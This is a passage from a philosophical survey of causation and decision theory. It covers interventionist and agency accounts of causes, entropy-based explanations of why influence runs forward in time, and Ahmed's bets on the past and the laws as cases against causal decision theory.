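If the past and the laws rule out the smoker continuing to smoke, what makes it true that she would die earlier if she did? Lewis would describe a possible world with a small miracle in it. Ismael distrusts explanations that rely on other possible worlds, because nobody can observe those worlds. She would point to the smoker's lungs, and to what doctors have learned from other people about how lungs respond to smoke. She accepts counterfactuals that we can derive from rules for mechanisms, and rejects the rest unless somebody explains what evidence there could be for them.

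This answer covers what happens after the act but not how the act comes about. Ismael does not say whether a small miracle or a different past would have led the smoker to light another cigarette. For most purposes she does not need to, because the smoke would have harmed the smoker's lungs in either case. But an agent may care about the laws or the remote past for their own sake, as Dorr's Frank cared about the law he had defended. Frank needs to know what would have been different before his act as well as after it, and a model of the parts downstream of the act does not include what came before.

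Ismael raises another objection herself. A good physical theory seems to let us combine components in any way we like, with each combination being a possible state of the universe. If so, there is a lawful history in which the smoker lights a cigarette this evening and everything around her is as it actually is at that moment. We can then use the test of replacing one patch of the cross-section, which needs only global laws and a principle about combining parts. Only the actual past then rules out her smoking, and the global laws do carry information about local variation after all.

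She replies that we believe in all these possible universes only because we already know what the components are and how each behaves. She also distinguishes two meanings of "global law". One is the law by which our own universe evolves, which leaves out how the parts would behave in other arrangements. The other is a theory of which universes are possible. We can recover the causal facts from that theory because we built it from rules for parts. She concedes that the principle about combining parts is not a truth of logic and that philosophers dispute it.

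The reply is convincing about how we come to know these things, but it does not settle what makes them true. A critic could agree that physicists learned the laws by studying small systems and still hold that small systems behave as they do because of the laws of the whole. Ismael says in a note that she considers the source of our beliefs about what is possible and the source of the facts to be the same question, but she does not argue for this. *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* (Woodward 2023) allows that underlying laws and mechanisms might give a better account of what causal claims mean than counterfactuals about interventions do. None of this affects the smoker's decision, because if we can combine parts freely, Ismael and her critic agree about what would happen if the smoker kept smoking.

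They disagree about worlds where we cannot combine parts freely, such as the two-state world. Ismael concedes in *Causation in a physical world* that one can invent very simple worlds, and worlds whose laws restrict the initial conditions, where nobody could extract causal information from the global laws. She thinks the rules for the components can still be basic in such worlds, and that these cases show only that we cannot recover those rules from the global laws.

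But nobody in the two-state world could discover those rules in any other way either, because nobody there could observe the gene without the clear lungs, or test one while holding the other fixed. By Ismael's own standard for accepting counterfactuals, there seems to be no reason to accept either the lung model or the gene model. She could say that one of them is true although no possible experiment would support it, but then she would lose the link with experiment that was her best argument against globalism. Or she could say that in such a world there is no fact about whether stopping works. The second answer fits her empiricism better, and it gives up little, since our world is full of lungs, genes and smokers in many combinations. But she seems to lean towards the first. In a note to the 2018 paper she writes that discovering causal structure would be impossible in a universe without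 random or pseudo-random processes, which suggests that the structure would be there anyway.

### Treating one's own act as exogenous

A smoker who believes in determinism knows that her decision has causes, so if she treats it as exogenous, she may seem to be pretending that it has none.

Calling a variable exogenous describes how a model treats it, and the variable may have any number of causes outside the model. When a laboratory assistant sets a dial as she pleases, her choice has causes too, but they probably have nothing to do with the experiment. According to a note in *Causation in a physical world*, a variable is free for these purposes if it is uncorrelated with the variables of interest. Coin tosses meet this requirement even under determinism. Ismael thinks that human decisions often meet it as well, because they break the correlations between what a person does and what happened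 before.

Free choices are often not interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an experimenter who looks up the atmospheric pressure and freely decides to set a barometer's needle to match. His settings are correlated with storms, so they are not interventions. The smoker in the gene story is in the same position. However carefully she deliberates, people who decide as she does have the gene more often than people who decide otherwise. If she could treat her act as exogenous only when its causes were unrelated to how long she lives, she could not do so here. But she needs to do so here, because otherwise she will wrongly think that stopping helps.

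Ismael's requirement applies when the smoker wants to learn from other people's decisions what stopping does. The causes of those decisions should then be unrelated to health by any other route. The requirement doesn't apply when she already has a causal model and wants to use it, because she can replace the equation for her own act whatever its causes are. Pearl makes this distinction about taxes. In the years covered by economists' data, governments raised and lowered taxes in response to economic conditions, so the tax rate was endogenous. A government comparing two new policies wants to know what each would do under the same conditions, so it should cut the link between economic conditions and the tax rate and treat the rate as exogenous. It can do this even though it knows that economic conditions will influence its decision.

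This shows that a determined agent can coherently work out what each of her options would bring about, but not that she should be guided by the result. Ismael says we need causal information because we need to know how our actions will affect the future, regardless of how the past affects those actions. Causal decision theorists already believe this, and she gives no argument that would persuade anyone else. An evidential decision theorist can accept both equations of the gene model, agree that setting S would not change G, and still tell the smoker to stop, because stopping would be good news.

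## Agency theories and the direction of influence

Evidential decision theory treats the smoker's act as evidence about her genes. In a 1929 manuscript, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey held that while a person is still deciding, none of the acts she is considering makes any past event more or less probable for her. In this sense, he wrote, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". The smoker's friends can still treat her act as evidence about her genes, and so can she when she looks back on it later.

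Ramsey suggested that the general difference between cause and effect arises from the situation of a person deciding what to do, who starts from her possible acts and works out what would probably follow from each. Someone who only wants to describe or classify events has no use for the difference. In *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, a lecture for the centenary of Russell's paper on causes, Price argues that Ramsey saw something Russell had missed. Russell thought that the past seems fixed mainly because we remember it. But if you bought a ticket for yesterday's lottery and have not heard the result, you have no memory of who won, and it is still useless to try today to make your ticket the winner.

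Agency theories of causation, which explain causes as an agent's means to ends, develop Ramsey's idea. R. G. Collingwood, Douglas Gasking and G. H. von Wright all proposed such theories, and as far as Price knows, none of them realised that Ramsey had had the idea before them.

### Agent probabilities

Peter Menzies and Huw Price's 1993 version of the agency theory relies on what they call agent probabilities. The agent probability of an outcome, given an act, is how probable the outcome is if we suppose that someone does the act freely, setting aside whatever in the past would ordinarily have led to the act. Roughly, one event causes another if a free agent would make the second more probable, in this sense, by bringing about the first.

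Price's *The practical arrow* illustrates the idea with an example about doughnuts. Suppose that 20% of a café's customers grew up in Berlin, and that the share is 60% among those who choose a certain doughnut and 10% among everyone else. A waiter who sees a woman choose that doughnut should raise his probability that she grew up in Berlin from 20% to 60%. But suppose she has forgotten where she grew up and chooses the doughnut because she would like to have grown up in Berlin. Her choice then no longer reflects a Berliner's tastes, and the usual correlation no longer holds. The agent probability that she grew up in Berlin is 20% whichever doughnut she chooses.

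The same test gives a different result in the other direction. Parents who decide to raise a child in Berlin make a later craving for the doughnut more likely. So although a Berlin childhood and the craving are correlated, the childhood causes the craving and not the other way around.

In the world with two possible pasts, agent probabilities match the results of interventions, so they distinguish the lung story from the gene story. But nobody in that world could discover these probabilities, because it has no varied cases of people acting to observe.

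Price's explanation of why the correlation breaks down is plausible for doughnuts, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose the gene directly affects the decision, so that people who carry it decide to stop however they reason. The correlation between stopping and the gene would then survive deliberation. On Price's account, an effect is something that stays correlated with an act when an agent controls the act, so stopping would seem to bring it about that the person had the gene. Price does not rule out influence on the past in general. He credits the philosopher Michael Dummett with showing that a person can coherently take herself to affect a past event, as long as she cannot find out about it before she acts.

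Most people would rather say that stopping is useless in the gene story. An agency theorist can get this answer by saying that a person whose gene controls her decision is not acting freely. But in a deterministic world, the past settles every decision, including free ones. An act must then be free because of how the agent reasons about it, in particular because she sets aside its past causes, and an evidential decision theorist will ask why she should set them aside.

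Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, offers a practical answer. Jack needs to get to town and can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody thinks this is a reason to hire it. If we designed a robot to make such choices, Schwarz argues, we would give it information about the likely effects of its motor commands but not about their possible causes. Otherwise it might choose a command because it preferred the past that went with it, even though it has no real influence on the past. He suspects that evolution designed us in roughly this way.

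### Circularity, and causes before agents

Schwarz's explanation assumes that the robot cannot influence the past. That is reasonable for his purposes, but it means the explanation does not help someone who wants to explain influence itself through agency. Critics make a similar complaint that agency theories as a whole seem circular, because they explain causing in terms of bringing about, and to bring something about is to cause it.

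Menzies and Price can answer that we understand acting before we have any theory of causes. They criticize the Humean tradition for assuming we know the world only by observing it, when we also know it as agents who intervene in it. On this view, a child who has pulled a cloth to reach a toy already has the experience that the concept of causation depends on, much as someone who has seen ripe tomatoes can learn the word "red" without a definition.

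Price gives another answer in his discussion of Ramsey. He takes Ramsey's "consequences" of our acts to mean events whose probability depends on the act from the agent's point of view. This defines consequences in terms of probability, without mentioning causes.

This moves the difficulty to the instruction to set aside the act's own past. To set aside only the events that led to the act, we must already know which events caused it. Treating the act as irrelevant to everything earlier, as Ramsey did, avoids this problem but simply assumes the difference between past and future. Price himself complains that Ramsey gives no reason why the events that an act can be evidence for should all lie in the future.

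The other standard objection is that there were causes long before there were agents. An asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs when no one was around who could have used it as a means to an end. Agency theorists reply by comparing causes to colours. Philosophers call colours secondary qualities because we explain them partly through their effects on observers, but tomatoes would still be red in a world without eyes, since they would look red to us if we were there. Similarly, Price describes causes as variables that we imagine under an agent's control, and we can imagine someone deflecting the asteroid even though nobody could have.

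This reply gives the right answer about the dinosaurs, but it requires an imagined agent who can move an asteroid without disturbing volcanoes or sea levels. Her act is then an ideal intervention of the kind that Woodward and Pearl describe. Price admits that the more idealised the agent is, the closer the theory comes to theirs, but he thinks Woodward and Pearl still need real agents to explain why influence ordinarily runs from earlier to later.

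### Predicting one's own decision

Ramsey claims that the smoker's act gives her no evidence about the past. This may depend on a second claim, that she cannot predict the act while she deliberates. Price defends the second claim by noting that it is odd to say "I know I'll vote for Obama, but I'm still making up my mind." He extends the point from knowledge to degrees of belief, arguing that a deliberating agent cannot take herself to have any evidence about what she is going to do.

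If this is right, it supports Ramsey by a simple fact about probability. When the probabilities involved lie strictly between 0 and 1,

P(gene | stop) > P(gene) if and only if P(stop | gene) > P(stop).

Stopping is evidence of the gene if and only if the gene is evidence that she will stop. So if facts about her genes can't give her evidence about her decision, her decision can't give her evidence about her genes.

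The extension to degrees of belief is doubtful. Schwarz's Jack knows that he will take the bus, yet he can still compare it with the limousine. A smoker who has tried and failed to quit nine times may think she is unlikely to manage it tonight and still weigh her reasons. Ramsey allowed that a person can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a question of fact, but only by dissociating herself from her future self. That may describe how the smoker thinks about next month, but it is less convincing as an account of how she thinks about the next five minutes.

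One argument for the ban on self-prediction concerns bets. If someone offers the smoker a bet that she will stop tonight, she can make sure of winning it, so the odds she accepts show what she is willing to do rather than how likely she thinks she is to stop. But this may only show that bets are a bad way to measure a person's confidence about her own acts.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) criticises the metaphor behind the ban, that we view our own conduct from two standpoints. The paper traces the metaphor to Kant, who wanted to reconcile science with freedom and held that scientific methods could not reveal the activity of the rational will. Recent writers have dropped Kant's metaphysics but kept the metaphor, which the paper argues confuses more than it clarifies. A player who predicts that she will lose a match has a different attitude from one who decides to throw it, but both expect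 to lose.

A weaker rule is easier to defend. Perhaps the smoker must not treat the question as closed before she decides it, or must not use a prediction of her decision as her reason for making it. Either rule would explain what is odd about the remark on Obama. But neither stops her from thinking that people with the gene are more likely to stop, and then stopping is evidence that she has it. A version of the ban strong enough to answer the evidential decision theorist is therefore hard to believe, and a believable version leaves the dispute where it was. (The designers of programs that reason about their own code have sometimes imposed a strong version as a rule.)

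### Why the future looks open

Ismael also connects deliberation with a limit on self-prediction, but she attributes the limit to the way making a prediction can affect what is predicted. In *Decision and the Open Future* she looks for literal content in the familiar image of a future that is still coming into being. She develops the answer in *The Open Universe*, which starts with a computer that stores every physical fact and displays the answer to any question. Someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Whatever it displays will be false, although another computer could answer the same question correctly. The first computer fails because giving an answer changes the fact that the answer is about, which Ismael calls interference.

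People are in a similar position. If the smoker decides to stop after a sleepless night, and her partner then says he knew she would, she may be annoyed enough to light a cigarette. Until she acts, any forecast of what she will do can become a reason to do something else, so she cannot treat her act as a settled fact for her to discover. Ismael thinks this explains why the future seems open to someone making a decision. Ignorance alone would not explain it, since we are ignorant of much of the past and it does not seem open to us.

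None of this conflicts with determinism. An outside observer might predict everything that happens, including the smoker's annoyance and her cigarette. Rovelli, commenting on Ismael's paper, points out that deliberation is a physical process, and that we can describe it as considering alternative futures because it helps determine which future comes about.

Jack's choice of the bus shows that interference can be very weak, since someone can tell him what he will do and he will still do it. Ismael could reply that he could still use the forecast as a reason to do otherwise, and that she needs only this potential. But the smoker can have that potential in the gene story as well as the lung story. Interference explains why the smoker doesn't regard her decision as already made, but something else must explain what the decision is good for.

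### Which way influence runs

Ismael explains that we affect the future because our acts leave traces. If you walk across a beach, you can expect to leave footprints, and an intelligent agent considers such traces when choosing her acts. Price accepts this but thinks it explains only half of what we want to know. The physics that connects an act with later events also connects it with earlier ones, so we still need to know why an agent shouldn't consider those earlier events too when choosing her acts.

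To show what is missing, Price adapts the angels of Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. Each angel sits on a Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do. The angels neither want nor decide anything. Their presence may interfere with the person's behaviour and upset their own predictions, but they have no sense of controlling anything. An angel can treat its human's choice of doughnut as a sign of where she grew up. This evidential connection fails only for someone who chooses, and it fails on the side of the act where the choosing takes place. That side is the past, because we deliberate before we act.

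Price concludes that the direction of causation reflects the direction in which agents like us deliberate. He compares our plans to turtles that hatch on an east-facing beach and can set out only eastwards. There might be creatures elsewhere in the universe who deliberate in the opposite direction from us, and for them causes would come after their effects by our clocks. Price calls his position causal republicanism because he thinks of causation as republicans think of political authority, as something real that people created.

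Dummett would have disagreed with part of this. He imagined intelligent trees that can observe events but cannot act. He thought they would still notice an asymmetry, because in a world like ours it is much easier to explain events by what came before them. In a world that ran backwards, where apples leapt from the ground onto branches, the trees would explain events by what came afterwards. If he was right, the asymmetry exists independently of agents, although only agents could acquire our full concept of a cause.

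This dispute makes little difference to the smoker. All human beings deliberate in the same direction in time, so it is a fact for all of us that spraying swamps prevents malaria and that burying blankets does not. If Price is right, that fact is about agents like us as well as about swamps.

### A low-entropy past

Price agrees that our own direction presumably has a physical source. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer try to derive the direction of influence from that source. Ismael sets out the three assumptions of Albert's theory:

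- The laws of motion are Newton's, and they work equally well in both directions of time.
- The universe began in a state of very low entropy. (The entropy of a large-scale state is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the volume of microscopic arrangements that would produce it.)
- Given a system's large-scale state, every microscopic arrangement compatible with it is equally probable.

Together these assumptions make the present full of information about the past. For example, tracks in the snow show where a skier went, but nothing on the slope shows where the next one will go. To find out what an act influences, we suppose that the act were different, hold the rest of the world's present large-scale state fixed, and work out what probably came before and after. According to *Backward Causation*, Albert tests whether one actual event caused another by asking whether the second would have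 occurred without the first. Loewer instead considers possible human interventions in his version of the theory.

In the smoker's case, if we replace the stubbed-out cigarette with a burning one, her school reports and family photographs stay the same and are still evidence of the same childhood. There are no comparable records of her old age, so her later health can vary with the act. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* argues that, given the present large-scale state and the universe's low-entropy beginning, an intervention does not change the probabilities of past events. The paper adds that the asymmetry appears only when we describe the world on a large scale.

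Frisch (2007), in *Does a Low-Entropy Constraint Prevent Us from Influencing the Past?*, criticises both Albert's and Loewer's accounts. To see the problem, suppose that fire has destroyed every record of the café woman's childhood and everyone who knew her is dead, so that her choice of doughnut is the only remaining trace of it. If we alter the choice and leave the rest of the present alone, a different childhood becomes more probable, so by Albert's test she seems to influence where she grew up.

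A defender of the theory can reply that the agent's brain also carries a trace of her childhood, and that this trace produces her taste in doughnuts. If the trace is large enough to belong to the large-scale state, the theory holds it fixed, and altering the choice no longer affects the probable past. But the theory does not hold fixed the microscopic details of her brain, so if her choice depends on those, some influence on the past may remain. She could hardly use this influence, since she would have to know about a correlation that has left no other evidence. So the theory may explain why there are no effective strategies for changing one's childhood, even if it doesn't show that influence on the past is impossible.

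Other philosophers doubt that entropy explains why we cannot influence the past. In *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence is not Statistical*, Adlam (2022) argues that we cannot do so because the structure of the universe allows only processes that cannot produce contradictions, such as an act that prevents its own cause. If so, the asymmetry would not depend on statistics.

### A reversible world with causal arrows

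In *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps*, Ebtekar and Hutter build a model in which one-way influence comes from reversible laws. Each object has a visible state and an endless row of hidden dice. At each step, the row shifts by one place, and a rule updates the object's visible state using the next die and the visible states of any objects that influence it. Every step is deterministic and reversible. The only special assumption is that the dice start out fair and independent of one another and of everything visible.

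In their main example, an object moves along a number line. At each move, its die determines whether it goes up by one, goes down by one or stays put, with equal probability. A memory records its position between the first and second moves. Suppose the object starts at 0 and the dice show "up" and then "down".

| Time | Object | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | blank |
| After the first move | 1 | blank |
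| After the recording | 1 | 1 |
| After the second move | 0 | 1 |

The table shows an ordinary random walk and an ordinary record when it is read downwards. Someone who sees only the visible states has at most a one in three chance of guessing the next move. When the table is read upwards, the object moves, seemingly by miracle, from 0 to exactly the number in the memory, although the two are not interacting, and then returns to its starting point. It would do so however the dice had landed, because the dice are correlated with the visible states at the end of the process.

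If we ignore the dice, the visible states form a network of the kind Pearl uses, whose arrows point away from the time when the dice were independent. If we make the dice independent at the end instead of the beginning, the arrows point the other way. Ebtekar and Hutter treat these causal arrows as basic and use them to derive why entropy grows and why records exist, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

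The model proves that deterministic, reversible laws are compatible with one-way networks. Its inventors acknowledge that it doesn't show that our universe works like this. They also choose which objects interact, and when, so the model doesn't explain why there are separate mechanisms. Much like Pearl, they concede that a network of the whole universe represents only probabilities. They defend a causal reading of the arrows for parts of the universe that occur many times in different surroundings, which is close to Ismael's position.

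They give an evolutionary explanation of why agents reason about interventions. An agent's act may be the fixed output of an algorithm in its brain. If the algorithm imagines several acts, estimates what each would lead to and selects the best, the agent will tend to do better than rivals with cruder algorithms. The acts it imagines but never performs correspond to what other agents do in the same situation. A determined agent therefore has a good reason to consider acts that the past has ruled out. This explanation does not show that causal reasoning always does best, since one-boxers would make more money in a population that often met Newcomb's predictor.

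### If causal claims are useful but not true

Eagle agrees with Price that people cannot do without causation, although fundamental physics contains no causal relation. He sees three ways to respond. We could eliminate causal claims, but then we would lose the distinction between effective strategies, such as using mosquito nets, and ineffective ones, such as building mock airstrips. We could try to reduce causal claims to physics, but physics alone does not determine which unlikely interferences to ignore. Or we could supplement physics with further constraints. If those constraints describe extra features of reality, physics is incomplete, which Eagle is reluctant to accept. In *Causal Fictionalism* he therefore explores the idea that we should keep using causal models to decide what to do without believing they are literally true.

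Navigators do something similar when they calculate a ship's position as though the stars were attached to a sphere around the earth. There is no sphere, but the calculation can still be right or wrong, and a wrong one can wreck the ship. On this view, "stopping smoking lengthens life" is correct within the causal fiction, and "buying a TIAA policy lengthens life" is mistaken. The difference depends on a mixture of physical facts, probabilities and the practical interests of people who have to act. A fictionalist could even accept the conclusion of the one-act argument as literally true and still advise the smoker to stop.

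The claim that causal reasoning is useful is itself causal, because it means that causal reasoning helps people get what they want. If all causal claims are fictional, so is this reason for keeping the fiction. It isn't enough for the fictionalist to say that people who reason causally tend to get what they want. TIAA's customers tend to live long, but that is no reason to buy a policy. The fictionalist does better to admit that the usefulness of the fiction is part of the fiction. The smoker can then keep all the advice she had before, including the advice to go on thinking about causes. But she wanted to know whether stopping literally makes her life longer, and she can no longer say that it does.

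## Bets on the past and on the laws

The smoker can usually ignore the dispute about what would have come before a different choice, because it makes no difference to her lungs. But the dispute matters when an agent's goal includes the facts that a theory of counterfactuals holds fixed. The philosopher Arif Ahmed invented two bets that give an agent such a goal, one about the past and one about the laws of nature. He argues that CDT gives bad advice about both bets and that EDT gives good advice.

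### A bet on yesterday

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, an early version of a paper he published in 2014, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie two bets on the proposition P that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. She believes Billy, and she is a soft determinist, so she thinks that the past and the laws determine her choice and that it is still free. For Ahmed's purposes, "free" means only that a decision theory should be able to advise her.

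| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Let utility go by dollars, and let p be Suzie's credence in P. Nothing she does now affects yesterday, so under CDT she gives P the same weight when she evaluates each bet:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead of Bet 2, whatever p is. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, yesterday's state did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work all this out before she chooses.

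For EDT, the relevant credences are conditional on the act. C(P | Bet 1) is 0 and C(P | Bet 2) is 1, so

V(Bet 1) = −1

V(Bet 2) = 1

and she should take Bet 2.

No lawful history contains the $10 win or the $10 loss. A causal decision theorist takes them into account anyway because of Lewis's small miracles. Suppose Suzie takes Bet 2 and wins $1. If she had taken Bet 1 instead, a few extra neurons would have fired just before she moved, yesterday would have been the same, and she would have won $10. Now suppose she takes Bet 1 and loses $1. If she had taken Bet 2 instead, she would have lost $10.

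### The case for Bet 2

Ahmed thinks Bet 2 is so obviously right that it is hard to argue for. He points out that a bookmaker could be certain of making a dollar from anyone who takes Bet 1, and could repeat the game indefinitely. Kment agrees with him in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, and compares Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

Ahmed also redescribes the choice as a bet on whether the laws will hold for the next five minutes. In every possible world that a follower of Lewis would consult, the payoffs are these:

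| | The laws hold | Something violates the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | loses $1 | wins $10 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that the laws will hold, so Bet 1 looks like a bet against a certainty. A causal decision theorist can answer that she must not give each column the same weight in both rows. On Lewis's theory, a violation would have occurred only if she had chosen otherwise, so whether the laws hold is not independent of her act. Ahmed offers the new table only to make the intuition more vivid, not as a separate argument.

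Ahmed uses a tennis match to explain what he thinks CDT gets wrong. An oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, and that Nadal will win all those on clay. If their next match is on clay, you should bet on Nadal. He thinks a causal decision theorist who recommends Bet 1 is like someone who bets on Federer, because she judges the bets by how they do across many nearby worlds, even though Suzie knows how each does in the actual world. This comparison will persuade only people who already think that choosing an act is like forecasting a result, and causal decision theorists deny that it is.

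Ahmed discusses both bets in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, where he pictures Suzie's decision as a choice between two roads that were always separate, rather than as a fork in one road. P is true in the past of one road and false in the past of the other.

### Four objections

Someone might object that the original table should not list outcomes that Suzie knows cannot occur. Without them, she chooses between losing a dollar and winning one, and a causal decision theorist can recommend Bet 2. Ahmed replies that defenders of CDT cannot drop these outcomes under their own formulations of the theory. Before she decides, Suzie gives some credence to P. She must give the same credence to the claim that P would be true if she took Bet 1, so she must give some weight to winning $10.

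Another defense of CDT is that, on Menzies and Price's agency theory, Suzie does influence P. The correlation between P and her bet follows from determinism, so it seems to hold however freely she chooses. In that case, P would be true if she took Bet 2 and false if she took Bet 1, and CDT and EDT would agree.

Ahmed answers that if determinism is true, this would make every human act a cause of the past events that determined it. He doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all, but admits he cannot prove otherwise. Anyone who accepts the consequence may take his argument to show that if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

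But the agency theory may not have this consequence, because an agent sets aside her act's own past when she assigns agent probabilities. If Suzie sets aside all of it, she imagines an act that yesterday's state did not determine, so her bet is no longer evidence about P and the theory supports Bet 1. If she still assumes that something in the past determines her act, the theory supports Bet 2. An agency theorist therefore has to say how much of the past a free agent should set aside, which was also the hard question in the gene story.

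A causal decision theorist may also admit that Bet 1 loses money, but reply that Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor had already shown that an agent who follows CDT can be certain to do worse. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people take both boxes even then, whereas everyone he has asked about Suzie's case prefers Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who insisted that CDT does not really recommend Bet 1. He adds that only a very strange person would believe in an infallible predictor, while some of his close friends are soft determinists.

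The last objection is that the problem lies with soft determinism, because a determined agent may not be free in any sense that makes decision theory apply to her. Ahmed answers that decision theory is meant to help with the decisions people actually face, whatever physicists discover about the laws. If CDT applied only to undetermined agents, any evidence for determinism would be evidence that CDT does not apply to us.

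He also argues that a similar case arises when the laws involve chance. Suppose the laws make a certain past state Q 20% probable given that Suzie raises her hand and 80% probable given that she lowers it. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. Lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Raising her hand is better by $2 whether or not Q is true, so under CDT she should raise it. But people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, since 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, and people who lower them gain 20 cents. This version is much less persuasive than the original, because it is just Newcomb's problem with a fairly reliable predictor, and causal decision theorists have long accepted that two-boxers do worse on average.

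### What is Suzie betting on?

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (EDC, ch. 5), Schwarz thinks that the bet on the past persuades people because of how Ahmed describes it. P is the proposition that yesterday's state caused Suzie to take Bet 2, so it is true only if she takes Bet 2. She can therefore make P false by taking Bet 1, even though she cannot alter yesterday's state itself. On this reading P is partly under her control, and she should take Bet 2 under CDT too.

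Ahmed recognises that his first statement of P is only approximate. More exactly, P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. When we consider a world with a small miracle, "the laws of the actual world" still refers to our laws. So whether P is true there depends only on the state of that world on that day, and that state is the same as in our world.

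Schwarz replies that the word "actual" causes problems of its own. Suppose you can bet that everything is just as it actually is, and win $1 if you are right, or bet that something is different, and win $10 if you are right. The first bet seems impossible to lose. But suppose you take it. If you had taken the second bet instead, your bet would have been different from what it actually is. So it seems that you would have won $10, and that under CDT you should bet against a logical truth.

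The mistake is to read the sentence in two ways. When we think about what you are betting on, we take "actually" to refer to whichever world turns out to be real, so the sentence must be true. But when we ask what would have happened, we take it to refer to this particular world, and the sentence could easily have been false. Schwarz thinks the same shift affects P. On the first reading, P is true if Suzie lowers her hand and false if she raises it, so it is again under her control.

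He also asks how Billy is supposed to find out who has won. If Billy looks at Suzie's hand and infers whether P is true, her winnings depend on her hand and not on the remote past. She would then lose a dollar by raising her hand, and causal decision theorists have no reason to tell her to raise it.

We can remove these problems by naming a particular system of laws and letting Suzie simply want the remote past to have been such that, under those laws, she lowers her hand. She also slightly prefers raising it. Schwarz thinks the case now looks like Newcomb's problem, with the state of the remote past in the role of the prediction. He has no strong intuition about it but leans towards raising the hand. This weakens the case for EDT considerably. Most of the appeal of Bet 2 seems to come from versions in which Suzie controls what she is paid. Without those versions, people who take both boxes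 in Newcomb's problem have no new reason to change their minds.

### A bet on the laws

None of this affects Ahmed's other case, which he published in 2013. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) describes a scientist who is writing the conclusion of a paper about a system of deterministic laws, L. She has excellent evidence for L and must either affirm L or deny it. She cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her, while being wrong is worth 0. It seems obvious that she should affirm L.

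Suppose she is 99% confident of L, thinks she is as likely to affirm it as to deny it, and takes her choice to be no evidence either way about L. Suppose also that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did. On Lewis's theory, her situation is as follows:

| What is actually the case | Her credence | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms it | 0.495 | right | right |
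| L is true and she denies it | 0.495 | wrong | wrong |
| L is false | 0.01 | wrong | right |

If L is true and she affirms it, she could have denied it only after a small miracle. L would then have been false, and her denial would have been right. If L is true and she denies it, a small miracle would have had to come before an affirmation, so the affirmation would have been wrong. Adding up the credences gives

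U(affirm) = 0.495

U(deny) = 0.495 + 0.01 = 0.505

and under CDT she should deny the theory she believes. The exact figures do not matter, because in no row is she right to affirm L and wrong to deny it. More evidence for L can never make affirming it the better choice. Under EDT there is no such problem, since V(affirm) is 0.99 and V(deny) is 0.01.

If she follows this advice, she will have trouble explaining herself to her colleagues. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines what someone in her position would have to say. She would say that she believes L but had no way of being right, because she is denying L, and L would have been false if she had affirmed it. She would add that her colleagues, who affirmed L, ought to thank her, because their answers would have been wrong if she had behaved differently. Dorr's Frank could defend his foolish behaviour in the same way.

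Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition about this case, which he considers the real challenge to CDT. The scientist is betting on the laws of nature, which nobody thinks she influences. The problem comes from Lewis's counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren point out that if we use L and its negation as the dependency hypotheses in Lewis's formula, affirming L has an expected utility of 0.99, the correct value. But L does not qualify as a dependency hypothesis if it would have been false had she chosen differently.

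### Letting the past vary

We could instead follow Dorr and suppose that if the agent had chosen differently, the past would have been slightly different and the laws the same. This yields the advice Ahmed wants about both bets. But the same problem then arises for bets on the past. In *Decision-making under determinism*, the agent has strong evidence, perhaps from God, for a description of the early universe that, together with the laws, entails that she will lower her hand. She affirms the description by lowering her hand and denies it by raising her hand. If the description is true and she lowers her hand, she affirms something true. But on Dorr's theory, the description would have been false if she had raised her hand, so her denial would also have been correct.

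Kment turns this into a bet for money, with the same payoffs as Suzie's, on whether yesterday's actual state, together with whatever the laws are, determines that the agent keeps her arm down. If we hold the laws fixed, raising the arm has the same $9 advantage as Bet 1. Schwarz's complaint about the word "actual" applies to Kment's case too, but not to the case about God. Dorr could reply, as he did about Lavinia, that nobody could grasp a description detailed enough to settle what a hand will do. That makes the case remote from ordinary life, but it does not explain what the agent should do in it.

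Another bet causes trouble for EDT. Suppose God has given the agent strong evidence both for the laws and for a description of the early universe, and she must affirm or deny that both are true. If they are, she will lower her hand, which is the sign for affirming them. So if she raises it to deny them, she is certain to be right, while if she lowers it, she runs a small risk of error. Under EDT she should therefore deny something for which she has excellent evidence. Schwarz thinks she should affirm it. This is less obvious than in the scientist's case, because someone who wants only to answer correctly has a good reason to choose an answer that cannot be wrong.

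### Elga's proof

Replacing Lewis's counterfactuals with some others might seem a promising way to save CDT, but Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no such replacement can give a causal decision theorist everything she wants. He considers all suppositional decision theories. On a theory of this kind, the value of an option is its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it:

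U(A) = Σ P_A(w) · v(w), summed over the possible worlds w,

where v(w) is the value of w and P_A is the probability function that results from starting with the agent's credences and supposing A. The only requirement on P_A is that it be a probability function that gives A probability 1. In EDT, supposing A means conditioning on it. In the standard versions of CDT, it means working out what would be the case if the agent did A.

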